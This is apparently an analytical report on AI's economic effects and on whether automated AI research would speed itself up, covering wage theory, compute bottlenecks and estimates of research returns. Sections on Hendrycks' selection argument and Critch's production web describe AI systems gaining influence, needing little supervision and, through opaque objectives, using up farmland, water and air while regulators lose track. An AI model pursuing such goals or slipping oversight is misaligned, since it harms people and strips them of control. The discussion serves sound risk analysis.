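### What comparative advantage can and cannot guarantee

The best-known reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, however good AI becomes. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than someone else would. Smith's example is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still leaves the typing to the secretary, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he cannot spend on deals.

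Smith applies this to a doctor. An hour of her work is worth $200 to a patient. A certain amount of compute could provide either an appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. If AI sees the patient and the doctor sits idle, the total value is $1,000. If the doctor sees the patient while AI does the engineering, the total is $2,200. It therefore makes sense to employ the doctor even though AI is five times better at her job.

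Her pay depends on what compute is worth in other uses. Since AI is five times as productive, it needs a fifth of the compute to match an hour of her work. At first this fifth would cost $400, so she can charge the full $200. If chips become so plentiful that the same compute is worth less than $200 in its best remaining use, her maximum fee falls because AI can do her work as a doctor for less.

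| Value of the compute in its best other use | Cost of AI that matches an hour of the doctor's work | Most the doctor can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |

She has a comparative advantage and can find work in every row, but in the last one she may not earn enough to live on. Barnett's objection is that the theory shows people gain from trading with AI, but not that they gain enough to buy food. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, similarly objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that break down when conditions differ too much from those it was developed for.

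Smith thinks the last row is unlikely. As AI produces more, society gets richer and finds more valuable uses for compute, so the alternative uses need not lose value however many chips there are. Restrepo's model partly supports this, since the value of a unit of compute settles at a positive level. But the compute needed to match the doctor can also fall. If AI became a hundred times better than her at medicine while engineering stayed at $2,000, matching an hour of her work would cost $20.

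Smith's reply is strongest when the shortage is specific to AI. A shortage of chips, for example, limits AI without raising anyone's cost of living. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed much less, so he infers that obstacles other than energy limit compute production. If those obstacles persist, AI will stay expensive enough for people to earn good wages.

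The reply is much weaker when AI and people need the same scarce resource, as Smith accepts. If creating more compute takes only energy, running more AI could be profitable even if people starve as a result. He compares this to agribusiness on the Colorado River, which uses most of the water and sometimes leaves nearby households short, and to nineteenth-century India, where cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he added that the real economic danger of AI is that it could use up the land and energy people need. He now presents the essay as an argument for some legal limit on data centres.

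### Selection for reinvestment

The argument so far concerns prices at a given moment, but competition also changes who owns things over time. Suppose two groups of owners start out equally wealthy. The savers reinvest everything they earn and grow 30% richer each year, while the spenders consume part of their income and grow 20% richer. After 30 years, without any theft or broken contracts, the savers hold about 11 times as much as the spenders, (1.3/1.2)<sup>30</sup>, or 92% of the total.

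Even if the savers began with only 1% of all wealth, they would hold about 10% after 30 years and more than half after 58. Something similar may already happen on a small scale. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live mainly on capital, so a shift of income from labour to capital could also raise the share of income that owners reinvest.

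In this example, the spenders are 237 times as wealthy after 30 years as when they started, and can buy far more of anything that factories can produce. The only things they can buy less of are those in fixed supply, such as farmland or riverside sites. If everyone bids in proportion to their wealth, the spenders' share of the land falls from half to 8%.

Hutter thought that selection would also shape the goals of AI systems. In his virtual society, programs that aim to acquire computing power get more of it than others, so they spread. Before long, most programs compete for resources and limit their hostility only when doing so benefits them. They use up whatever is available, so resources become scarce however plentiful they were at first.

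Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection requires that systems differ, that their traits carry over to the next generation, and that some traits help a system spread. AI development meets all three conditions because developers copy what works. Hendrycks feared that competition between companies and between armed forces would favour systems that gain influence and need little supervision, even if nobody wanted that result.

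Selection does not always reward ruthlessness. Dog breeders have produced friendly animals by choosing which ones reproduce, and customers who reject dangerous AI similarly select for safer systems. The danger is greatest when the people who choose a system do not suffer the harm it causes or cannot see that harm in time.

The cost of looking after people also matters. An owner who gives up a tenth of a percentage point of growth to support others grows 29.9% a year instead of 30%, and after 30 years is only about 2% behind. As an economy grows, the same basic support takes up a smaller share of its output. Competition of this kind therefore puts owners who consume a third of their returns at a severe disadvantage, but has little effect on those who spend this small amount on keeping people fed. It would eliminate modest generosity only over a very long time, or where a tiny lead decides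 who survives, as it might in a war.

### The production web and gradual disempowerment

Selection can work through companies as well as through owners and programs. The main story in the AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is about companies adopting software that does most of a manager's job. Companies that hold back start to lose business, so nearly every company adopts it.

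In Critch's scenario, automated companies in materials, construction and utilities then begin to trade mainly with one another and replace their staff with software and robots. Critch calls this network the production web. For a long time it supplies people with cheap goods, which makes it hard for anyone to prove harm in court. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, which people need and machines do not.

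Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and then with banks that automate themselves to keep up, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up, no matter who is in front. Similarly, if one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers. He concludes that making each AI system safe may not be enough unless people also reduce the pressure to compete.

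A sceptic can ask why companies that serve their shareholders would destroy the air their shareholders breathe. Critch could answer that a board whose rivals move faster may tell its AI to consult it less often, even though every board would prefer that they all slow down. Small departures from what the owners want could then accumulate. This explains how people might lose track of what their companies do, but it does not fully explain why no company would notice an oxygen shortage or find it profitable to solve. The outcome in Critch's story also depends on flawed AI, because training has given the companies' systems opaque objectives that turn out to conflict with human survival.

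*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, extends the concern beyond companies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they have needed people to function. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles, people lose bargaining power even if they keep the right to vote. These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws can speed up automation.

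This account does not require a sudden takeoff or an AI system that seeks power. It is harder to test than the wage argument because it gives no threshold at which people would have lost control. Its weakest step is the claim that governments will stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need. Retired people do little paid work, but governments in many rich countries spend heavily on their pensions and health care. However, retired people vote, and they live in societies that still depend on workers, so their position may not show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

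### Ownership, scarcity and coordination

Low wages lead to poverty only for people who have no other income. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that full automation may cause wages to collapse while most people become much better off, because they also earn money from investments and other sources. In Barnett's equation, a thousandfold expansion with a 10% share for land halves wages but makes rents about 500 times higher. A family that owned a small plot would be rich, while one that rented its home and had no savings would face the higher rent with half the income. Wages therefore matter less than whether people keep what they own and whether taxes share out the gains.

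The resources must also stay scarce. The sunlight that reaches the Earth could power many more people and computers, but only if someone builds the solar panels and power lines to use it. If chips multiply faster than power stations, electricity could become very expensive for years even though there is no physical shortage of energy. Restrepo expects AI to help increase the supply of energy and land, which would limit the damage to wages. Farmland near cities would remain hard to replace.

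Finally, competition shifts resources from people to computation only if nobody agrees to restrain it. A company that voluntarily uses less electricity leaves more for its rivals, but a law that reserves power for households restricts all of them equally. Hutter thought that replacing competition with lasting cooperation might require a powerful world government and severe limits on individual freedom. Protecting food and electricity would probably take much less, because a single country can reserve its own farmland and power without waiting for others, though it would then have fewer data centres than its neighbours. In Critch's story, countries with strict rules relax them or lose influence, but a country could safely lose some influence if its neighbours did not use their greater computing power against it.

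## Whether automated research would speed itself up: estimates and measurements

How much time governments would have to write such rules depends partly on whether AI that does AI research would keep speeding itself up, which is the first disputed point. On a fixed stock of chips, it would do so if r is above 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Researchers have estimated r from past software progress, and more recently they have also studied how much AI helps the people who build it.

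### Estimates from the history of software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In one of Forethought's estimates, Eth and Davidson use the median class of algorithms, where efficiency on large problems has grown by 28% a year. The numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates have grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. This method can be rough. Most programmers do no research on algorithms, and Eth and Davidson call the estimate's assumptions questionable.

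*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) develops better methods, which treat progress as partly random. For example, the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish drifted upwards between 2013 and 2024 with many small fluctuations, and jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. A ratio of two averages cannot separate a jump like that from a steady return on effort. Where data are scarce, the paper starts from a wide range of plausible values for r and narrows it as far as the data allow.

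For image recognition, this gives a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Effort is measured by the number of researchers in the field, and progress by the compute needed to train a system to a given standard. Forethought lists central estimates from the same research group for four other fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. Eth and Davidson give these less weight because the fields have less in common with leading AI systems.

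They then adjust the figures by judgement, for the same reasons as Davidson and Houlden. This raises their best guess to between 1 and 4, and assuming a fixed stock of chips lowers it to between 0.5 and 2. The threshold lies well inside that range. Even with an r of 0.7, software could become roughly 30 times as efficient in about 300 days if the first doubling took a month.

A deeper problem is that nobody knows whose work to count as research effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that research on chess programs could mean the work of a few leading teams or that of everyone who writes game-playing software. Suppose a program's efficiency and the size of its team both double every year, while the whole field doubles every two years. Then r is 1 if only the team counts and 2 if the whole field does. Some technologies draw on so many kinds of research that no count seems defensible. Nicholas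 Bloom and his co-authors, who made the best-known estimates for other industries, gave up trying to analyze the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it.

In principle, the right measure of effort is the one that best predicts progress, but Erdil and his co-authors often could not find any measure that predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Research obviously does have an effect. But when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly over a short period, the data contain very little information about how strongly effort drives efficiency.

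### Language models

Language models matter most here, but the data on them are no better. In a 2025 essay, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models by counting published papers on language processing and deep learning. Their central estimate was above 1 and higher than their estimates for image recognition and reinforcement learning.

They put little trust in this result. Language models use residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of a network, an idea that came largely from computer vision. Counting only language papers misses such borrowings, while including all vision papers would add a lot of irrelevant work. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have raised it. They also consider values of λ, the effect of extra researchers, unrealistic when they are above 1,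 as they are in earlier estimates and in Chan and his co-authors' worked example.

Ho and Whitfill's second approach measures research effort by OpenAI's inputs instead of by papers. By their figures, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year from late 2022 to 2025, and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, so their measure of research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If software efficiency tripled each year, r was about 0.96. This estimate leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r, perhaps above 1.

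The rate of software progress is as uncertain as the rate of growth in effort. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho collected published estimates for the first stage of training and found that they range, including error bars, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Many rely on a few models whose training compute outsiders have had to guess. The older estimates also omit most of the gains from later stages of training. Ho's best guess, with those stages included, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If tenfold is right and OpenAI's inputs grew at the rate given above, r was about 2.0 instead of 0.96.

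Ho also gives a reason to think that all such figures are too high. Some innovations reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Someone who compared the two designs at the smaller scale and later at the larger one would record a fourfold improvement in software, even though nobody had invented anything in between. The usual estimates treat such gains as the work of researchers. If much of the measured improvement came from larger training runs, more researchers on the same chips would achieve less than the estimates of r imply.

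The experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the largest effects come from extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup>. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic. He also notes that capabilities improved during the past year without much growth in training compute, and that better data would explain this more easily than larger scale would. He now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, but he does not rule it out.

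### How strong the feedback would have to be

Estimates of r usually count more capable AI as if it were simply more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by dividing the feedback into three links. Progress in AI accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if the following product is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability

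The return to research is the same quantity as r. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have all grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimate the last link, from effective compute to capability, by comparing models' training compute with their ECI scores. Its value is about 6.5, so each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points.

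Nobody has measured the middle link, from the index to research effort, so Cunningham and his co-authors calculate how strong it must be. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. With a return to research of 1, the feedback sustains itself only if that increase raises research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

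The available evidence suggests a weaker effect. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not conclusively shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

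This conclusion depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If it grows tenfold, as Ho believes, and everything else stays the same, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The claimed 9% would then be enough, and the conclusion would be reversed. Cunningham and his co-authors do not make this calculation, which uses Ho's figure in their formula. The first and last rows of the table use the ends of his 80% range in the same way.

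| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

However, the other values might not stay the same. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, a value of 6.5 for the last link implies that the index rises by about 17 points a year. If efficiency actually grows tenfold a year but the index still rises by 17 points, each gain in efficiency must add less capability than the 6.5 figure implies, and the last link falls to about 4.4. The threshold then rises back to about 11%, so 9% is again too little.

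The 9% is also probably too high, because it relies on the staff's own estimate. The smaller gains in METR's survey would work out to only 2 to 4% a point over the same 16 points. Research also needs compute for experiments, so a gain in labour raises total research effort by a smaller factor. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, roughly its share of model development costs in one estimate, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3% a point.

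But an average over 16 points would hide a recent increase in the effect. Suppose AI made research four times as fast over all 16 points, but only 1.3 times as fast over the first eight. The effect over the last eight would then be about 14% a point, close to the original threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors expect this kind of increase. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were of little use.

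They also suggest estimating the middle link by multiplying the value of an extra ECI point to each AI worker by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers. Older studies imply that the first number is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a developer would reach the 15% threshold by spending about half of its research budget on running AI workers, but at 0.15 even the whole budget would not be enough. For the 7% threshold, between a quarter and a half of the budget would be enough.

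This approach makes it easier to see how the feedback could strengthen without a sudden breakthrough, because the share rises as a developer hands more work to AI. No company publishes the share, and it cannot be inferred from the hundredfold rise that OpenAI reported for internal coding, because a share that began at 0.01% would still be only 1%. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that the share of total spending is still low.

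### Measurements of AI at work on AI

Most figures for AI's effect on productivity come from asking the people who use it. The main exception, now of historical interest, is a 2025 METR trial, which found that AI tools from early that year made experienced open-source developers less productive. A year later, respondents to surveys by METR and Anthropic reported large gains. The tools had improved a great deal, but a trial and a survey measure different things, so the change from a measured loss to a reported fourfold gain does not show how fast the benefit has grown.

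People may also report how much faster they complete the tasks they give to AI, rather than how much more they achieve overall. A programmer who does half of her work four times as fast and the rest at her old pace is 1.6 times as fast in total. Anthropic's count of merged code does not rely on anyone's estimate, but it also covers only part of the work.

Tests of what AI can do without help have had mixed results. Developers report that their leading models generally beat people who have had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making code run faster, but solve few complex debugging problems. Reviewers have rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers. But when Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI attempt research on its own, they found weaknesses in both its choice of ideas and how it carried them out.

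Anthropic has also compared Claude with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. This comparison is more informative than counting lines of code, because most of the speed-up in AI 2027's forecast depends on such judgement. But Anthropic tested its own product, and an advantage in single decisions does not show how much sooner a whole project would succeed.

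Rapid gains could also fade. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model development where results are easy to check. The parts it can't improve then limit training, just as weak links limit the economy. If two processes use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one, it can at most halve the total compute needed. Progress would be very fast for a few months and then stop until AI could improve the other process too. A few months of rapid progress would therefore be weak evidence that the feedback can sustain itself.

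Ho and Whitfill argue that controlled experiments would now be more informative than further analysis of old data. Their proposals include randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute to see how much software progress each group makes, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They also want to know how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would think a software explosion less likely, although AI might be able to improve data as well. The most useful tests need as much compute as a leading developer's largest training runs, so very few organisations could carry them out.

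*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, is more pessimistic about such experiments. For the next year or two, they would have to use AI that probably cannot do all of AI research. Its work would bring diminishing returns, as apple picking does once only the high branches are left. A system that could do all of the research might behave differently, so a disappointing result now would not settle the question. This objection applies mainly to tests of AI systems as researchers. Experiments on how well algorithms carry over from small runs to large ones would be informative whether people or AI had invented the algorithms.

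### What forecasters and AI researchers expect

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting other events, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. His forecast is compatible with those in the pilot study, because a system could build its successor unaided and still take as long as people do. Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, gave about a 15% chance that automated research would bring a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year.

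Interviews give a better idea of the reasons behind such numbers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

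Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement of existing methods. The academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen confident objections proved wrong.

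Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Several participants said academic culture rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the subject there risked looking like a crackpot. Sceptics replied that companies have to impress investors, so they tend to exaggerate. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Company researchers have better evidence, since they work with systems that outsiders have not seen. But they also have less reason to doubt it, so their confidence is not a substitute for published measurements.

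Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions half a year later bears directly on this point. It favours the company researchers, but the evidence is limited because it comes from one company's test of its own model.

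The interviews cannot show how common these opinions are, because most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part, and they found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They also defined automated research loosely, as AI that contributes meaningfully to the development of leading models, so participants who expect it do not necessarily expect that people will have nothing left to do.

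Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that can greatly speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it for their own use, four expected public release, and the others thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a release would help competitors. If those ten are right, outsiders will have to estimate how much automated research speeds itself up from what the companies choose to report.

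## Whether fixed computing power, data or coordination would stop the acceleration

The estimates of r come from years in which developers' stocks of chips grew quickly, so even an r well above 1 does not show that software would keep accelerating if those stocks stopped growing. The estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers assumes that the chips do nothing else, but they would also have to run the researchers' experiments and train the next model. The researchers would also need data and a way to divide up the work.

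### A ceiling on the speed of research

Sceptics of a software explosion argue that AI research is empirical. Nobody knows whether an idea works until someone tests it, and tests use compute. Economists can make this objection precise with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, applies it to AI research. With equal weights on labour and compute, the formula is:

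S = (½ × C<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here S is the speed of software progress, C is experimental compute and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace compute. It equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with compute fixed the speed can never exceed 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>. This limit is 32 times today's speed if ρ is −0.2, but only twice today's speed if ρ is −1.

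| ρ | σ | Speed with 2 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

The ceiling is also proportional to C, so a developer that moved half of its experiment chips to running more AI researchers would halve the ceiling.

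Research can be very fast for a while under such a ceiling, but it cannot keep accelerating, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose software efficiency doubles every three months today and r is 1.2, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. If research jumps to 32 times its present speed and stays there, the first doubling takes about three days and the first five take two months. The first eight take a year, and the next two together take more than two years. With an r of 2, the first year would include between 11 and 12 doublings. Today's pace would produce four doublings in a year, though developers need a growing supply of staff and chips to sustain it.

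### Davidson's reasons to expect a high ceiling

Critics of the software explosion have used a ρ of −0.4 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for US manufacturing, a value that would cap research at a little under six times its present speed. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research, partly because the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in the data behind them.

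In the table, doubling the labour speeds up research by 33% if the ceiling is 2, by 40% if it is 32, and by 41% if there is none. Data on small changes would have to be extremely precise to tell these cases apart. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap survey that would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, but a manager could not tell a 40% speed-up from a 41% one.

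The manufacturing estimates also concern the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. That is slightly more than the maximum speed-up from any amount of labour if ρ is −0.4. The figure is only a guess, but the respondents have worked with both average and excellent colleagues.

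Another reply is that organisations adapt. Labour and capital replace each other more easily over long periods, with a ρ near zero, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think quickly could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. But they would still need to find out which new way of working produced better AI, and that might take the same scarce compute.

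Davidson's most important reply is that research depends on experiments, and better software reduces the computing power each one needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of ability. In the formula, C and L then double together, so S doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the ceiling would rise as fast as the software improved.

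A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better software does not increase their number. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that progress does not strictly require near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence against the claim that it partly depends on them, since research staff multiplied during those years and some of the measured progress may have come from the larger training runs themselves.

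Finally, Davidson estimates ρ from the ceiling. He argues that researchers with unlimited labour could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process. He therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, list similar ways around the shortage and add that some algorithmic progress needs no experiments.

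These are sensible reasons for a high ceiling, but the formula adds no further evidence for one. Someone who guessed a ceiling of 5 would get a ρ of −0.43 from the same formula. Davidson also says that values between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, although in the table the results already differ threefold after a thousandfold increase in labour. In the Forethought note, he estimates an overall 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

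### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in AI companies' choices. They gathered 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method assumes that a company does its research as cheaply as it can. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the company will use more compute per employee, and the size of that shift gives σ. If the relative price halves and compute per employee doubles, σ is 1. The smaller the shift, the more the company needs both compute and employees because it can't easily replace one with the other.

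Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for two versions of the model. In one, researchers work with raw compute, and σ is 2.58. Halving the relative price of compute would then raise compute per employee sixfold, and fixed compute would not put an upper limit on research. In the other, researchers work with near-frontier experiments, so the model uses research compute divided by the compute that the company spends on training, and σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

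The versions disagree because the first uses the price of compute, while the second uses the price of an experiment sized as a fixed share of the largest training run. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run uses a hundred times as much of it. An experiment at 1% of that size then costs ten times as much as before. If the company also spends a growing share of its budget on compute, the first version implies that it is switching to something that has become cheap, while the second implies that it is paying more for something it cannot do without.

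Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. Although the first has better data behind it, adding training compute to the calculation should not change the estimate of σ if that version is correct, but the estimate falls sharply.

The data cannot settle the matter, because outsiders do not know how much compute these companies used for research. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which said that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and they applied that fraction to every company in every year. In the second version, this fraction determines the number of near-frontier experiments, so that number is constant in their data. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

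The fraction is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. This makes the ratio of experiments to training nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define training differently. An error of the same size in every year would not distort the results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both.

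The first version also leaves out the possibility that better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If they do, the real price of an experiment has fallen faster than the price of chips. Assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. This is too close to the threshold of 1 to show whether the true value is above or below it. Even a value slightly below 1 would limit the acceleration less than it seems to, because on the same assumption the supply of experiments grows as software improves.

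As of September 2026, Cunningham and his co-authors still considered the question unresolved. These data support only the conclusion that fixed compute could be a severe constraint or hardly one, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Even a successful experiment may be of little use on a fixed stock of chips if the improvement it finds works only at a larger scale. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors compared a modern transformer with an older design. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, extending their results to 10<sup>23</sup> operations gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from the transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger runs, while the other innovations they examined added little.

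Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what this could mean:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose T is 100. If A is 50, capability is 5,000. If automated researchers raise A to 100, capability doubles to 10,000. If they raise it to a million, capability is still 10,000, because the training runs are too small to make use of the better algorithms. But if the developer then doubles its training compute, capability immediately quadruples to 40,000. Under this formula, automated research would accumulate ideas that couldn't raise capability until the developer got more chips.

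Real algorithms are less strictly tied to scale. Researchers might find innovations that work equally well in runs of any size, or that greatly improve the largest runs a developer can already carry out. Ho suspects that both kinds are hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found more of them by now. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that few have been found because companies expecting ever larger clusters have looked for algorithms that suit those clusters. A company or an AI system confined to a fixed stock of chips would look for different ones, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

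The academic example is only mildly encouraging. For years, academics have had good reason to make the most of small training runs, but the leading models still come from very large ones. However, a few thousand academics are a poor guide to what millions of automated researchers might find.

Even if training is limited, models could still become more efficient to run, which would let the same computing power support a larger AI workforce. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r are for training efficiency, and that returns could differ on another measure of software quality.

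*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI research on a fixed stock of chips. For progress to accelerate in this model, AI must take on more kinds of research task, and each chip must also do more research, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. The paper estimates the returns on increasing research per chip at 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Its estimate for widening the range of tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold. Progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations. Those simulations count only the chips that run AI researchers, so including the chips needed for experiments and training would probably lower the odds.

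### Dividing the work among millions of researchers

Researchers can also get in one another's way, which the standard models represent with a fixed penalty. At the heavy penalty that Davidson and Houlden use, each doubling of the workforce makes research 23% faster. A million times as many researchers would therefore make it about 63 times faster, and adding more would always speed it up further. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no such rule can hold without limit. However many engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

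Trammell therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research and recombining the results. Progress depends on the number of researchers or on this technology, whichever is scarcer. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can make good use of more compute at once.

Two things limit how many AI researchers can usefully work at the same time. First, some computations have to wait for others. If a project needs five week-long experiments, and each depends on the result of the last, it takes five weeks. More chips would let a developer run many such projects side by side, but only faster chips or a better method would shorten any one of them. Second, a million researchers would have to coordinate to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit their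 improvements together.

The effect of automation depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps pace with the growth in research effort, the standard result holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

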